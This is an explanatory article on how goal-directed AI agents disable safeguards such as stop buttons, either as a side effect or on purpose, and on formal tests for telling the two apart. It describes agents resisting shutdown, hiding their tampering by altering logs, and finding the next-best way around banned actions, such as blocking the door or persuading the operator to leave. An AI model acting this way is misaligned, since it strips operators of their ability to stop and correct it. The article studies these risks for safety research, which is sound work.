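# Incidental and targeted circumvention of safeguards by goal-directed agents

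## Plans, safeguards and two ways of disabling them

A goal-directed agent is a system that chooses actions because it expects them to help bring about some outcome, such as a stocked shelf or a working computer program. People who run such agents usually put safeguards in place to limit, watch or stop them, such as a stop button, a permission or a log. An agent can disable a safeguard as a side effect of doing its task, or because disabling it helps achieve the outcome. AI safety researchers have studied both since the 2010s, and a claim about how often AI systems would disable their safeguards can refer to either.

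In a simple example, a robot has to carry a box across a room. A stop button on the wall halts the robot when pressed. The button's cable lies across some of the routes to the far side, and its plug is in a corner the robot doesn't need to visit to deliver the box. In one run, the robot takes a convenient route that crosses the cable and severs it by rolling over it. In another, a person gets up to stop the robot, and the robot goes to the corner, pulls the plug and then delivers the box. The button no longer works after either run.

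The robot example takes its box and room from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which describes a robot that knocks over a vase of water because the vase is in its path and its reward depends only on the box. The example combines two problems that *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents separately, in small grid environments for testing learning agents. In one environment, the agent earns its reward for reaching a goal cell, and the shortest path pushes a box into a spot from which the agent cannot push it back. In the other, the path to the goal passes through a cell that halts the agent half the time. A button off to the side disables the halting. Reaching it requires a longer walk, but an agent that makes the detour earns the highest reward on average.

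*Corrigibility* (2015) set out the problem of building an agent that accepts being switched off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues studied a stop button as a small model in that paper, and stressed that they did not expect to attach literal buttons to real agents. Today's AI has no such button. Strong systems run across many computers, so companies are experimenting with layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and cut off the resources they run on, as Axios reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Palisade Research tested a literal button in the laboratory for *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, and a language model steering a robot dog sometimes acted to prevent its shutdown after it saw a person press the button.

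### What the terms mean

A plan is a sequence of actions, or a rule for choosing them, that an agent could carry out. A robot's plan might be "go straight to the far wall" or "go straight to the far wall, but if someone approaches the button, go to the corner first." All the plans open to the agent in a given situation make up its plan space, including useless ones such as driving in circles until the battery dies. The plan space depends on the room as much as on the robot. Bolting a cover over the plug, for example, removes every plan that involves pulling the plug but leaves the plans that cross the cable.

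Circumvention is any outcome in which the safeguard no longer works, whatever the reason. It doesn't require the cunning that the word usually suggests, so severing the button's cable counts just as much as pulling its plug. Circumvention is incidental if the disabled button played no part in why the agent chose its plan, and targeted if it did. In targeted circumvention, the disabled button may be a means, as when it lets the robot finish its delivery, or an end, as when the robot's goal is to disable buttons.

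An observer therefore cannot tell from the robot's movements alone whether a circumvention is incidental or targeted. If a robot rolls over the cable in order to disable the button, the circumvention is targeted, even though the robot follows the same path as in the first run. Another robot might pull the plug because it needs the socket for its own charger. It chose to pull the plug, but disabling the button was not a reason for the plan, so the circumvention is incidental. Classifying real cases requires a test of what the agent was choosing for, and researchers have proposed formal tests.

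A safeguard can also survive because the agent misunderstands it. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) rewrote the gridworlds as text and gave them to language models without telling them what the symbols meant. One model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, scored very well on the board with the halting cell. Çağatan and Zhao read its runs and found that it had mistaken the cell for an item to collect. It walked straight into the cell and, when it was halted, concluded that it must have picked the item up. The safeguard worked, but the good score is not evidence that the model would leave a stop mechanism alone if it understood what the mechanism was.

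Official guidance combines the two kinds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines "interruptibility" as a state in which human operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent cannot tamper with the mechanisms for doing so. The robot fails to meet the first half of that definition in both runs. On a natural reading, "tamper" describes the plug case far better than the cable case, so an engineer who checked only for tampering could approve a robot that routinely cuts cables.

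Researchers disagree about how much has to go on inside a system for it to count as goal-directed. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override, requires only that the agent's behaviour look close to the maximization of some objective; the agent need not be sentient or malicious. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. It places an agent's performance on a scale from what random choice would achieve to what the agent could achieve with full use of its abilities, so a clumsy robot doing its best can be fully goal-directed. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no such measure is objective, because it shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

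This dispute hardly matters for whether a safeguard has been circumvented, since the button is disabled under any theory of agency, but it matters a good deal for whether the circumvention was incidental or targeted. Those terms describe why the agent chose its plan, so a weaker notion of choice gives a weaker notion of targeting. At the extreme, a runaway trolley that snaps the button's cable has circumvented the safeguard without making any choice that disabling the button could have influenced.

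### Agents as searches

One way to define "chose" is to require that the system ran a search. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. Behaviour alone does not establish that a system meets this definition, because the definition concerns its inner workings. The paper's example is a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in a bottle but runs no search; the human who designed it did the searching beforehand.

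Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described such a search in a talk that MIRI published as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. His agent is the enchanted broom from the film *Fantasia*, and its job is to fill a cauldron. The designer first writes a scoring function *U*, which is high if the cauldron is full and low if it is empty. The designer then writes a program that predicts the expected score of a possible action *a*, E[*U* | *a*]. A final piece of code spends some time going through actions and outputs one with a relatively high predicted score, which need not be the best because there may be no time to check every action.

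A robot in the broom's place might be scored only on whether the box reaches the far wall, perhaps with a small deduction for time. The score does not include the button, so if the route over the cable is slightly shorter, the search selects it. Amodei and colleagues argued more generally that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, and that the agent may then cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage in its task.

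In the second run, the score again leaves out the button, but the button affects the program's predictions about each plan. When a person is walking towards the button, the program predicts that going "straight ahead" will end with the robot halted and the box in the middle of the floor, so "corner first" scores higher. A score for boxes and a good enough model of the room can produce this result without anyone writing a dislike of stop buttons into the code.

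### The non-adversarial principle

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, described the *Non-adversarial principle* on Arbital, an online reference site with many pages on AI alignment. The principle holds that an AI's design should never bring it into conflict with its operators. The operators should never run a computation that searches for ways to hurt them and then rely on the search finding nothing. If an AI has an off-switch, its designers should first consider how to build an agent that favours having the switch, and then how to guard the switch.

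Part of the argument concerns responsibility. Everything that happens inside the computer follows from code that somebody decided to run, so a search for ways around the off-switch is already a mistake when it starts. Soares and colleagues made the same point in 2015 with a comparison that Arbital also uses: an engineer whose toaster burns the bread does not add a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

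The other, more important strand of the argument concerns what the designers know. They can rely on a search finding no way around their safeguards only if they have blocked every strategy it might consider, including those they never imagined. The Arbital page gives the example of an AI that is cut off from the internet but produces mobile phone signals by modulating its own memory accesses. It adds that this example cannot be the worrying one, because a human has thought of it.

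Barriers are still useful as a second line of defense. Nuclear power plants have concrete containment shells even though they are meant to run without meltdowns. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* distinguishes three approaches. Designers can direct the agent so that it searches a domain only for things they would want it to find, or limit it so that it doesn't search that domain at all. Opposing the agent with barriers is a backup for when both have failed.

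Directing the robot would mean giving it a score that places some value on a working button. Limiting it would mean using a planner that never considers the button. Limiting prevents targeted circumvention, because a planner with no representation of the button cannot pull the plug in order to disable it. It does not prevent incidental circumvention, because the same planner cannot choose to steer around the cable to keep the button working.

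Not everyone accepts the principle in its strict form. Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* takes it to the extreme, counting it as a bug if an AI would do harm if it suddenly knew everything and could bring about any outcome, however remote that scenario is. One reader replied beneath the page that safety under arbitrarily large gaps in power between an AI's subsystems would be nice to have but is very ambitious, and that designers may be able to say fairly precisely how large a gap is small enough. This reply is reasonable where someone can make that estimate, but designers then need to know how hard the harmful plans are to find, because their safety case partly depends on it.

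The principle's defenders also acknowledge that an agent can search for ways to defeat its off-switch even though designers seldom write a search for that purpose. A capable enough search for ways to fetch coffee will also cover ways to avoid being switched off, because the machine cannot fetch coffee once it is off. Arbital lists keeping the searches people want from including ones they don't want as a major open problem.

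Removing an agent's incentive to resist shutdown would not stop it from disabling a safeguard incidentally. Soares and colleagues analysed an agent whose score compensates it exactly for being shut down, so it will give up nothing to change the chance that someone presses the shutdown button. (They found that it could still have perverse reasons to arrange a press after bad news.) Such an agent will also give up nothing to keep the button working. If it writes the control software for a fleet of construction machines, it will not accept even a slight inconvenience to make them obey a shutdown command.

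### Common or rare, and among which plans

As long as designers cannot fully choose which searches they run, the number of circumventing plans a search could find matters. Suppose a robot searches for ways to deliver a box, and some of the plans it considers would stop the button from working. Whether it chooses one of those plans depends on how many there are and how well they score.

When few plans disable a safeguard, that rarity protects it much better against accidents than against a search that can get a higher score by disabling it. Counting the plans that cross the cable can roughly predict how often the robot will cross it, because a planner indifferent to the cable will cross it about as often as the routes it ranks highly happen to. If few of those routes cross it, the button will mostly survive. A robot moving at random would hardly ever pull the plug either, but a search that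 predicts a bad score for a halted robot will choose a plan that pulls the plug if that plan scores highest, even if it is the only such plan.

The answer also depends on which plans are counted. Most of the things a robot could do in a room never deliver the box, and many go nowhere near the cable. Among the plans that do deliver the box, the share that disable the button may vary with the layout of the floor. Among those that deliver it even though a person is on the way to press the button, the share may be very high. A list of plans contains circumvention, but that circumvention can't be classed as "incidental" or "targeted" without a goal and a way of selecting plans, because both terms describe a choice. A claim that plans which disable a safeguard are common or rare should therefore specify the kind of circumvention and the set of plans.

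## How to tell a means from a side effect

Philosophers and courts have long distinguished what people aim at from what they merely expect. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) writes that people intend, in the strict sense, their ends and the means they choose to reach them. They may foresee other consequences without intending them in this sense. In Jeremy Bentham's terms, which Foot borrows, people *directly* intend their ends and means and *obliquely* intend the other consequences they foresee.

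The doctrine of double effect holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect that it would be wrong to cause as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates this with two bomber pilots. The terror bomber kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, while the tactical bomber attacks a military target and expects just as many civilians to die. Under the doctrine, only the tactical bomber's raid can be permissible.

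The distinction also has a practical use that doesn't depend on accepting the moral claim. Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who steers away from five men towards one. If the one man finds a foothold on the tunnel wall and survives, the driver does not jump off and kill him with a crowbar. But a judge who wants to calm a mob by framing and hanging an innocent man has to see that the man dies some other way if he proves hard to hang. The box-carrying robot shows the same contrast. If the button's cable survives the wheels, the robot continues to the far wall, but if the plug is stuck, a robot that needs the button disabled has a reason to try something else.

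English murder law draws the line elsewhere. In *R v Woollin* (1998), a man had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to cause serious injury, but the trial judge told the jury that it could still find intent if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of it. The House of Lords held that this blurred the distinction between intention and recklessness, and substituted manslaughter for the murder conviction. It kept a narrower test under which, in Lord Steyn's words, "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result."

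Lord Steyn added that "intent" need not mean the same thing throughout the criminal law. The test's status is also not fully settled, since LawTeacher's *R v Woollin* quotes a later judgment that did not regard the case as laying down a substantive rule of law. Still, if a robot is certain its route will cut the cable and doesn't care, the dead button is a side effect under Foot's distinction but intended under the *Woollin* standard.

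Everyday judgment doesn't reliably distinguish a means from a side effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research by Joshua Knobe in which people were more likely to call a result intentional when they disapproved of it. An engineer annoyed that an agent shut down a monitoring process may therefore conclude that the agent did so on purpose, even if the shutdown was a side effect.

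### The closeness problem

Telling a means from a side effect depends on how the effects are described. In an example of Foot's, cave explorers are trapped behind a fat man stuck in the cave's mouth while the water rises, and they have a stick of dynamite. Foot thought it would be ridiculous for them to claim that they meant only to blow him into small pieces and merely foresaw his death. But she saw that defenders of double effect would have trouble saying how close an effect must be to what someone aims at to count as part of the aim.

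The problem is worse than the cave story suggests. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, discusses the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's argument that the terror bomber doesn't need civilians to die, only to appear dead until their government surrenders. The plan would work just as well if they sat out the raid in deep shelters without the government's knowledge. Delaney, in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, describes the general pattern, in which an apparently intended bad effect turns out to be an intended neutral effect with a foreseen bad effect close beside it. McMahan warns that if agents intend only what is minimally necessary for their ends, the doctrine becomes "limitlessly permissive," since hardly any plan needs a death as such.

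Treating everything close to the means as intended also has drawbacks. McMahan considers a person whose only defence against a lethal attack is a flamethrower. This person plausibly intends to incapacitate the attacker and merely foresees his death. But if killing civilians is too close to making them look dead to be a side effect, killing the attacker may also be too close to incapacitating him to be one.

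The philosopher Warren Quinn proposed a way around the problem. On his account, it is enough that the agent deliberately involves the victims in something that serves the agent's purpose and harms them. The terror bomber intends the explosions to strike the civilians, so it doesn't matter whether he strictly intends their deaths. McMahan calls this the most promising version available but objects that it is too broad, because someone who summons a person for jury duty also deliberately involves them in a way that restricts their liberty. Quinn's further condition, that the act must infringe a right, exempts the summons but creates other problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no clear resolution.

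Stop buttons raise the same difficulty. A defender of the plug-pulling robot could say that it needed only half a minute in which no halt signal reached its motors, and that the dead button was a by-product. If we describe aims this finely, no agent would ever count as circumventing a safeguard on purpose. Conversely, a critic of the robot that unplugs the button to free the socket for its charger could say that unplugging the button simply *is* disabling it.

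Unlike a bombing victim, a safeguard has a function, so whoever classifies the cases can use that function to fix the description in advance as "a press would not stop the robot." The robot that had to get past an approaching person needed this to be true. The robot with the charger needed only a free socket, and its plan would have worked equally well with a working button on a different circuit. Fixing the description this way doesn't resolve the bombing case, but it prevents every targeted circumvention from being redescribed as incidental.

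### The guarantee test

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) makes the distinction precise enough to apply to AI systems. In the simplest form of its test, an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if another action would become just as good for the agent once the same outcome was guaranteed to follow it.

In Ward and colleagues' first example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the car were going to be destroyed anyway. Bob would still light the fire, because without it he gets no payment, so he did not intend to destroy the car. If the payment were going to arrive anyway, he would have no reason to light the fire, so he did intend to collect it. His certainty about the car does not affect the result, as the test deliberately covers direct intent and leaves out oblique intent.

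Another example is a robot that fetches coffee. It has to acquire beans, work the espresso machine and resist attempts to switch it off before the coffee arrives. If any of these steps were sure to happen without the robot's effort, the robot could drop that step from its plan. It therefore intends each of them, including resisting shutdown, even though it was built only to fetch coffee.

The simple test fails when an agent has several reasons for acting. Suppose Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, wants her friends to think well of her and wants the tax deduction. Each benefit is worth 2 to her and the donation costs her 3, so no single benefit would be enough to make her give, but all three together leave her 3 ahead. If she were sure of getting the deduction without giving, keeping her money would be worth only 2, so she would still give. The simple test then implies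 that she didn't intend to get the deduction and, by the same reasoning, that she didn't intend either of the other two benefits.

Ward and colleagues fix this by guaranteeing sets of outcomes. If Alice is sure of any two benefits, keeping her money is worth 4 and she no longer wants to give. Each benefit belongs to such a pair, so she intends all three. Donating also puts her on the charity's mailing list, and the newsletter could be added to one of these pairs and count as intended. The definition therefore requires the set to be minimal, meaning that no smaller set within it would be enough to change her decision. Any set that changes her decision still does so without the newsletter, so she doesn't intend to receive it.

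The definition also has to account for chance. In one example, a spy sends signals that steer enemy submarines towards minefields. Sometimes a signal fails to arrive and the submarine happens to head towards a minefield anyway. The spy is pleased, but did not intentionally cause that outcome. The definition therefore covers outcomes in particular *settings*, where a setting is one way that everything outside the agent's control could turn out.

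In the full definition, the agent follows a policy *π* and could have followed another policy *π′*. It intentionally causes an outcome *O* in a setting *e* if there is a set of variables *Y* that includes *O*, with a collection of settings *W* for each variable (those for *O* include *e*), such that

E[*U* | *π*] ≤ E[*U* | *π′*, with *Y* held in *W* at the values it takes under *π*],

and no smaller choice of *Y* or *W* satisfies the inequality. *U* is the agent's utility, or score. The left side is what the agent expects from the policy it chose. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative if it got the outcomes in *Y* for free.

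Both sides use the agent's own beliefs, and an old philosophical example shows why that matters. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not kill him intentionally, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was.

### The two robots under the test

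Suppose a delivery earns the robot 100 points, minus one for every second the trip takes, and a halted robot earns nothing. The route over the cable takes 20 seconds and the route around it takes 25. Going to the corner to pull the plug and then crossing the room takes 30. The table shows the robot's choice in three situations and what the alternative would earn if the button were certain not to work.

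| Situation | Chosen plan | Alternative | Alternative with a dead button guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is near the button | Over the cable: 80 | Around the cable: 75 | 75 |
| A person will press it before the robot can reach the cable | Corner first: 70 | Straight ahead: 0 | 80 |
| A person will press it just after the robot crosses the cable | Over the cable: 80 | Around the cable: 0 | 75 |

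When nobody is near the button, the longer route would still earn 75 if the button were already disabled. A guaranteed 20-second trip would raise that to 80. The robot crossed the cable to save five seconds, so the circumvention is incidental even if the robot knew exactly what its wheels would do.

When the person will arrive early, the circumvention is targeted, because the robot takes the detour only to disable the button. Going straight ahead would earn nothing, since the person would halt the robot on the way. If the button were certain not to work anyway, going straight would earn 80, which is more than the 70 the robot got by going to the corner.

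The last row is harder because crossing the cable benefits the robot in two ways. It arrives sooner, and it cannot be halted. A dead button alone would raise the value of the longer route only to 75, and a 20-second trip alone would leave it at 0, because the person would still halt the robot. Both are needed to reach 80, so the robot intended both, as Alice intended each of her benefits. The circumvention is therefore targeted, although the robot would have taken the same route with no one there to halt it. A reader who finds this too harsh can use the simple test, which counts the circumvention as incidental, but that test also implies that Alice did not intend to get her tax deduction.

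If the person comes only one time in ten, the refinement for settings applies. To make the longer route as good as the route over the cable, the robot would need the shorter trip every time but would need the button disabled only when someone comes. So a robot that always crosses the cable out of habit disables the button intentionally in a tenth of its runs and incidentally in the rest.

### What the definition repairs, and what it leaves open

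Ward and colleagues started from a definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. That definition already included the idea of guaranteeing a minimal set of outcomes, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner needed to handle the case of a man who plants a bomb because he wants two people dead, but would have planted it to kill either one. The definition first identifies the variables an agent intends to affect, then the value the agent intends to bring about, which is the best one the agent considers possible.

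That last step causes the problem. Ward and colleagues describe a recommendation algorithm that scores when a user keeps watching, either because the videos suit the user or because they are addictive. It scores highest when the user falls asleep with the app running, though it cannot make anyone fall asleep. Under the older definition, the algorithm intends the sleeping user's watching, because that is the best outcome, but not the watching it caused with addictive videos. Under the new definition, it intends the watching it caused with addictive videos, but not the sleeping user's watching. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. An agent that benefits from a monitor's crash, without believing it could have influenced the crash, has therefore not caused it intentionally.

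Whether an effect counts as intended can depend on which other policies the agent's choice is compared with, and selecting those policies takes judgment. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of someone who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is staying unemployed, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, but if it is another job at the same pay, he intends only to impress her. Ward and colleagues keep this feature, so anyone explaining why an agent chose a plan should name the alternatives they compared it with.

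The problem of closeness also returns in the choice of variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a trolley case in which the side track loops back to the main line, so five people are saved only because the trolley hits a man on the loop. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, whoever pulls the lever intends the hit but not the death. If the model combines the two into one variable, that person intends the death as well. The mathematics doesn't determine which model to use. For a stop button, the variable should be whether a press would stop the robot, for the reason given above, and the modeller should choose it before checking what the model implies about intent.

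### Paths from decision to score

A diagram can sometimes rule out targeted circumvention without any numbers. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) represents a decision problem as a causal influence diagram, with points for the agent's decision, facts about the world and the agent's utility, and arrows for causal influence. It defines an *instrumental control incentive* on a fact *X*. Roughly, the agent has this incentive if, under every optimal policy, choosing how its decision affects *X* separately from how it affects everything else would change its expected utility.

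They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a directed path from the decision through *X* to the utility. In Bob's case, arrows run from the fire to the insurance payment and then to his utility. Another arrow runs from the fire to Alice's car, but no arrow leads on from the car. Ward and colleagues prove that the same criterion applies to intention. An agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the diagram contains such a path, and if it does, there is always some choice of numbers for the diagram under which the agent causes the outcome intentionally.

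A path therefore shows only what could happen. If somebody in the room may press the button, arrows run from the robot's route to the button, from the button to the delivery, and from the delivery to the score. The same diagram fits both a robot that crosses the cable to save time and one that pulls the plug. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams cannot compare the strength of different incentives, and that drawing one requires already knowing the causal relationships.

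Designers can also use the criterion to remove a path. Everitt and colleagues consider a recommendation system that could raise its click rate by making users' opinions more extreme. If its reward instead depends on a separate model's prediction of what the original user would have clicked, changing users' opinions no longer increases its reward. The system may still change their opinions, however. Everitt and colleagues point out that every optimal policy may affect a variable that has no influence on utility, and they count this as a side effect, not an incentive. An agent that is indifferent to its shutdown button can likewise break the button as a side effect.

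### Testing by behaviour

An outside observer rarely has access to an agent's beliefs or utility, so Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version. The observer fixes the outcome in the environment and checks whether the agent changes what it does. If the button doesn't work from the start and the robot still rolls over the cable, disabling the button was not, on its own, its reason for taking that route. If the robot stops visiting the corner, disabling the button was the reason for the detour. Later work uses similar logic when it reruns real transcripts with one fact changed or compares matched versions of a task.

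The behavioural version agrees with the original definition under two assumptions. The agent must be *robustly optimal*, meaning it picks a policy with the highest expected utility under every possible intervention. It must also drop its original policy as soon as that policy is no longer strictly better than the alternative. Real agents may not meet these assumptions because they have habits. For example, a robot trained only in rooms where somebody always reached for the button might keep pulling plugs when the button no longer works, and the test would then find no intention.

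Something like this happened in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to collect a coin at the right-hand end of each level. Lauro Langosco and colleagues found that an agent trained on the standard levels keeps running to the end even when the coin lies directly in front of it. Ward and colleagues conclude that this agent did not intend to get the coin or, since they could not check every set of outcomes, at least that the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained on levels with coins in varied places stops heading for the end when it meets the coin earlier, so it did intend to get the coin. Training rewarded both agents for collecting coins, so a statement about what a plan was "chosen for" can be true of the training process but false of the resulting agent.

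With language models, the intervention is usually a change to the prompt. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, that a user might be having a heart attack and was asking whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help rather than self-treat. When the prompt added that an ambulance was on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical attention.

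Ward and colleagues give a counterexample to their own test. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added a sentence in which the user claimed to know already how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives, because it stopped helping once that outcome was guaranteed.

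Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the French text was about until the added sentence named the explosive, much as Louis did not recognise his uncle. Or it may have known all along, and the explicit mention changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. They allow that in the second case it may have instructed the user intentionally. In either case, the added sentence did more than fix one outcome. Telling an agent that a monitor is already off could also have unintended effects, such as reminding it that monitoring matters or making it suspect a test. A change in its behaviour would then be poor evidence that it had wanted the monitor off.

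The opposite error is also possible. In the last row of the table, a robot whose button was already dead would still cross the cable, because the route is shorter. An experimenter who changed only the button would see no difference and miss one of the robot's two reasons for crossing.

### What to count

In two of the table's three situations, the robot drives the same route over the same cable, but this is incidental in one and a targeted circumvention in the other. The label depends on how the agent selected its plan, so adding an option can change the label of an existing plan. Suppose someone cleared a 20-second route that avoided the cable. A robot with nobody approaching would then have no reason to prefer driving over the cable. A robot racing an approaching person would prefer it only because it disables the button.

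Reasonable definitions of intent differ on foreseen side effects, so these need their own rule. Hal Ashton, whose criteria for intent in algorithms Ward and colleagues list in an appendix, would count them as indirectly intended. By his criteria, someone who bombs a plane for the insurance money indirectly intends murder. For counting circumventions, it is better to class a foreseen side effect as incidental, however certain the agent was of it. Unlike an agent that targets a safeguard, one that merely foresees damaging it will not look for another way to circumvent it if it survives, and that difference in behaviour is the main reason to separate incidental from targeted circumvention.

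Foreseen damage should still be counted separately. A robot that cuts cables because it doesn't know they are there may only need a better map. If it knows and cuts them anyway, a better map won't help, and somebody has to change what it is scored on. The rule also needs to state how probable damage must be to count as foreseen, since a robot might estimate a 60% chance that its wheels will cut the cable. Without a stated level, people can apply different standards, as the House of Lords recalled of an earlier murder case in which the three judges in the majority used "highly probable," probable and "a serious risk."

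In 60 of 100 imaginary deliveries, the stop button keeps working. In 25, the robot cuts the button's cable without knowing it. In 10, it cuts the cable while certain that it will do so, and in 5, it unplugs the button to avoid being stopped. The rate of circumvention is 40%. The rate of targeted circumvention is 5%, or 15% if we follow *Woollin* and count results the robot was certain of as intended.

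## When removing the safeguard helps the goal

Targeted circumvention starts when an agent uses its model of the world to predict that a safeguard might stop it before it finishes. Its search then finds an action that would keep the safeguard from working, and the agent weighs that action's benefits against its drawbacks.

Let *p* be the chance that the safeguard stops the agent, *V* the value of finishing and *c* the cost of disabling the safeguard. If a stopped agent earns nothing, leaving the safeguard alone is worth (1 − *p*)*V* on average. Disabling it is worth *V* − *c*, provided the action always works. Disabling therefore pays when

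*pV* > *c*.

Suppose finishing the task is worth 100 to an agent, and disabling the safeguard reduces that by 0.5. If the chance of being stopped is 1%, leaving the safeguard alone is worth 99 and disabling it is worth 99.5, so the agent disables it. If the chance is 0.1%, leaving it alone is worth 99.9, so the agent does that instead. The break-even chance is *c*/*V*, which here is 0.5/100, or 0.5%. The box-carrying robot earned 80 points for a direct trip and lost 10 by going to the plug first, so the detour is worth making only if the chance of being stopped is above 12.5%.

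An agent that can watch the room can wait to decide whether to disable the button. While nobody is near the button, *p* might be 1%, which is too low to justify the detour. Once somebody walks towards it, *p* is close to 100%. Such a robot could leave the button alone for a thousand deliveries in which nobody approaches it, then disable it the first time somebody tries to use it.

### Penalties and rules

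The obvious remedy is to penalize the agent for disabling the safeguard, but a fixed penalty works only up to the stakes its designer had in mind. A penalty *k* changes the condition for disabling to *pV* > *c* + *k*. In the 1% case, a penalty of 1 raises the right side to 1.5, which exceeds the gain of 1, so the agent leaves the safeguard alone. If the next job is worth 200, the gain rises to 2 and the agent disables the safeguard.

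Penalties also usually apply only if somebody notices. If the operators catch the agent 40% of the time, a penalty of 1 averages only 0.4. The agent's total expected loss falls to 0.9, so it disables the safeguard even on the job worth 100. It also now has a reason to tamper with the log to avoid being caught.

An agent that values the rule itself loses *k* whether or not anyone finds out, which removes the reason to hide. It will still break the rule for a large enough *V*, unless the rule ranks strictly above the task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses such a ranking. It proves that no single reward, added up over time, can meet all five of its criteria for corrigibility across a class of environments in which agents can switch themselves off or rewire their own rewards. It therefore gives safety separate scores that rank above the task score. However, if the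 top score is an expected value, the agent will give up any amount of the task for the slightest improvement in that score.

Designers could instead reward the agent when the safeguard stops it. A reward *s* reduces the gain from disabling the safeguard to *p*(*V* − *s*), but if *s* is larger than *V*, the agent has a reason to get itself stopped. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a robot whose reward for shutting down is so large that it shuts down even when it is working properly, so it produces nothing. Setting *s* equal to *V*, as in the agent that Soares and colleagues analysed, removes both incentives and is called utility indifference.

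### Instrumental goals

Disabling a safeguard to finish a task is an example of an *instrumental goal*, which an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that sufficiently capable AI systems would tend to share several instrumental goals, including surviving, acquiring resources and protecting their current goals from change. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, summarized the argument about survival as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Hastings-Woodhouse (2024), in *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?*, retells Omohundro's example of an agent that loves books and modifies its own hardware so that nobody can later turn it into a book burner. The safeguard in this case is the operators' ability to rewrite the agent's goals.

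In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for the general thesis that some things would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal across a wide range of goals and situations. Several theorems are meant to establish how wide that range is, though *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes how much they show about what an agent will do.

Bostrom's thesis, applied to safeguards, establishes that *pV* is often above zero, but whether an agent acts on this also depends on *c*. Thorstad (2026) makes a related objection in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. An agent may have several final goals, such as respecting human preferences as well as completing its task, and surviving can serve one while damaging another. Predicting what the agent will do therefore requires knowing its goals and how much each one counts. Thorstad is mainly concerned with shutdowns that would avert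 a catastrophe, and points out that a catastrophe would ruin many goals an agent might have.

This is a good reply to the claim that AI systems in general will resist being switched off. It has less force against the narrower claim that an agent will resist if it is scored on a single task, can easily disable the off button, and would not lower its score by doing so.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

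Designers who catch an agent disabling a safeguard may forbid the action it used. The agent's search then returns the next best plan, which may disable the safeguard another way. AI safety researchers call this the *nearest unblocked strategy*.

In the 1% case, the agent loses 1 point on average by leaving the safeguard working. Suppose it would lose 0.5 points by pulling the plug, 0.6 by wedging the box under the button, 0.8 by blocking the door so that nobody can reach the button, and 1.3 by talking the operator into leaving. If the designers forbid pulling the plug, the agent wedges the button. If they forbid that too, it blocks the door. If they also forbid blocking the door, the agent would lose more by talking the operator into leaving than it would gain, but this would change if the job were worth 200. Each ban raises *c* a little but doesn't change the agent's motive.

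Carey shows the pattern in a small game. A robot has a 10% chance of a programming error that flips a sign in its reward function. One path is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the human, but the faulty robot values it at 2 or 54 and always takes it. The human therefore has a 5% chance of losing 50, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the human can gain from the game.

Carey then hard-codes the robot to halt on command in certain states. The human can now play safely and earn 0.9 on average. But when Carey adds a path around those states, the faulty robot takes it. The hard-coding still works but never applies, so the expected loss returns.

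### An agent unsure of its goal

Another approach changes what the agent expects to lose by being stopped. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that tries to maximize a human's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. The robot can act at once, bypassing its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

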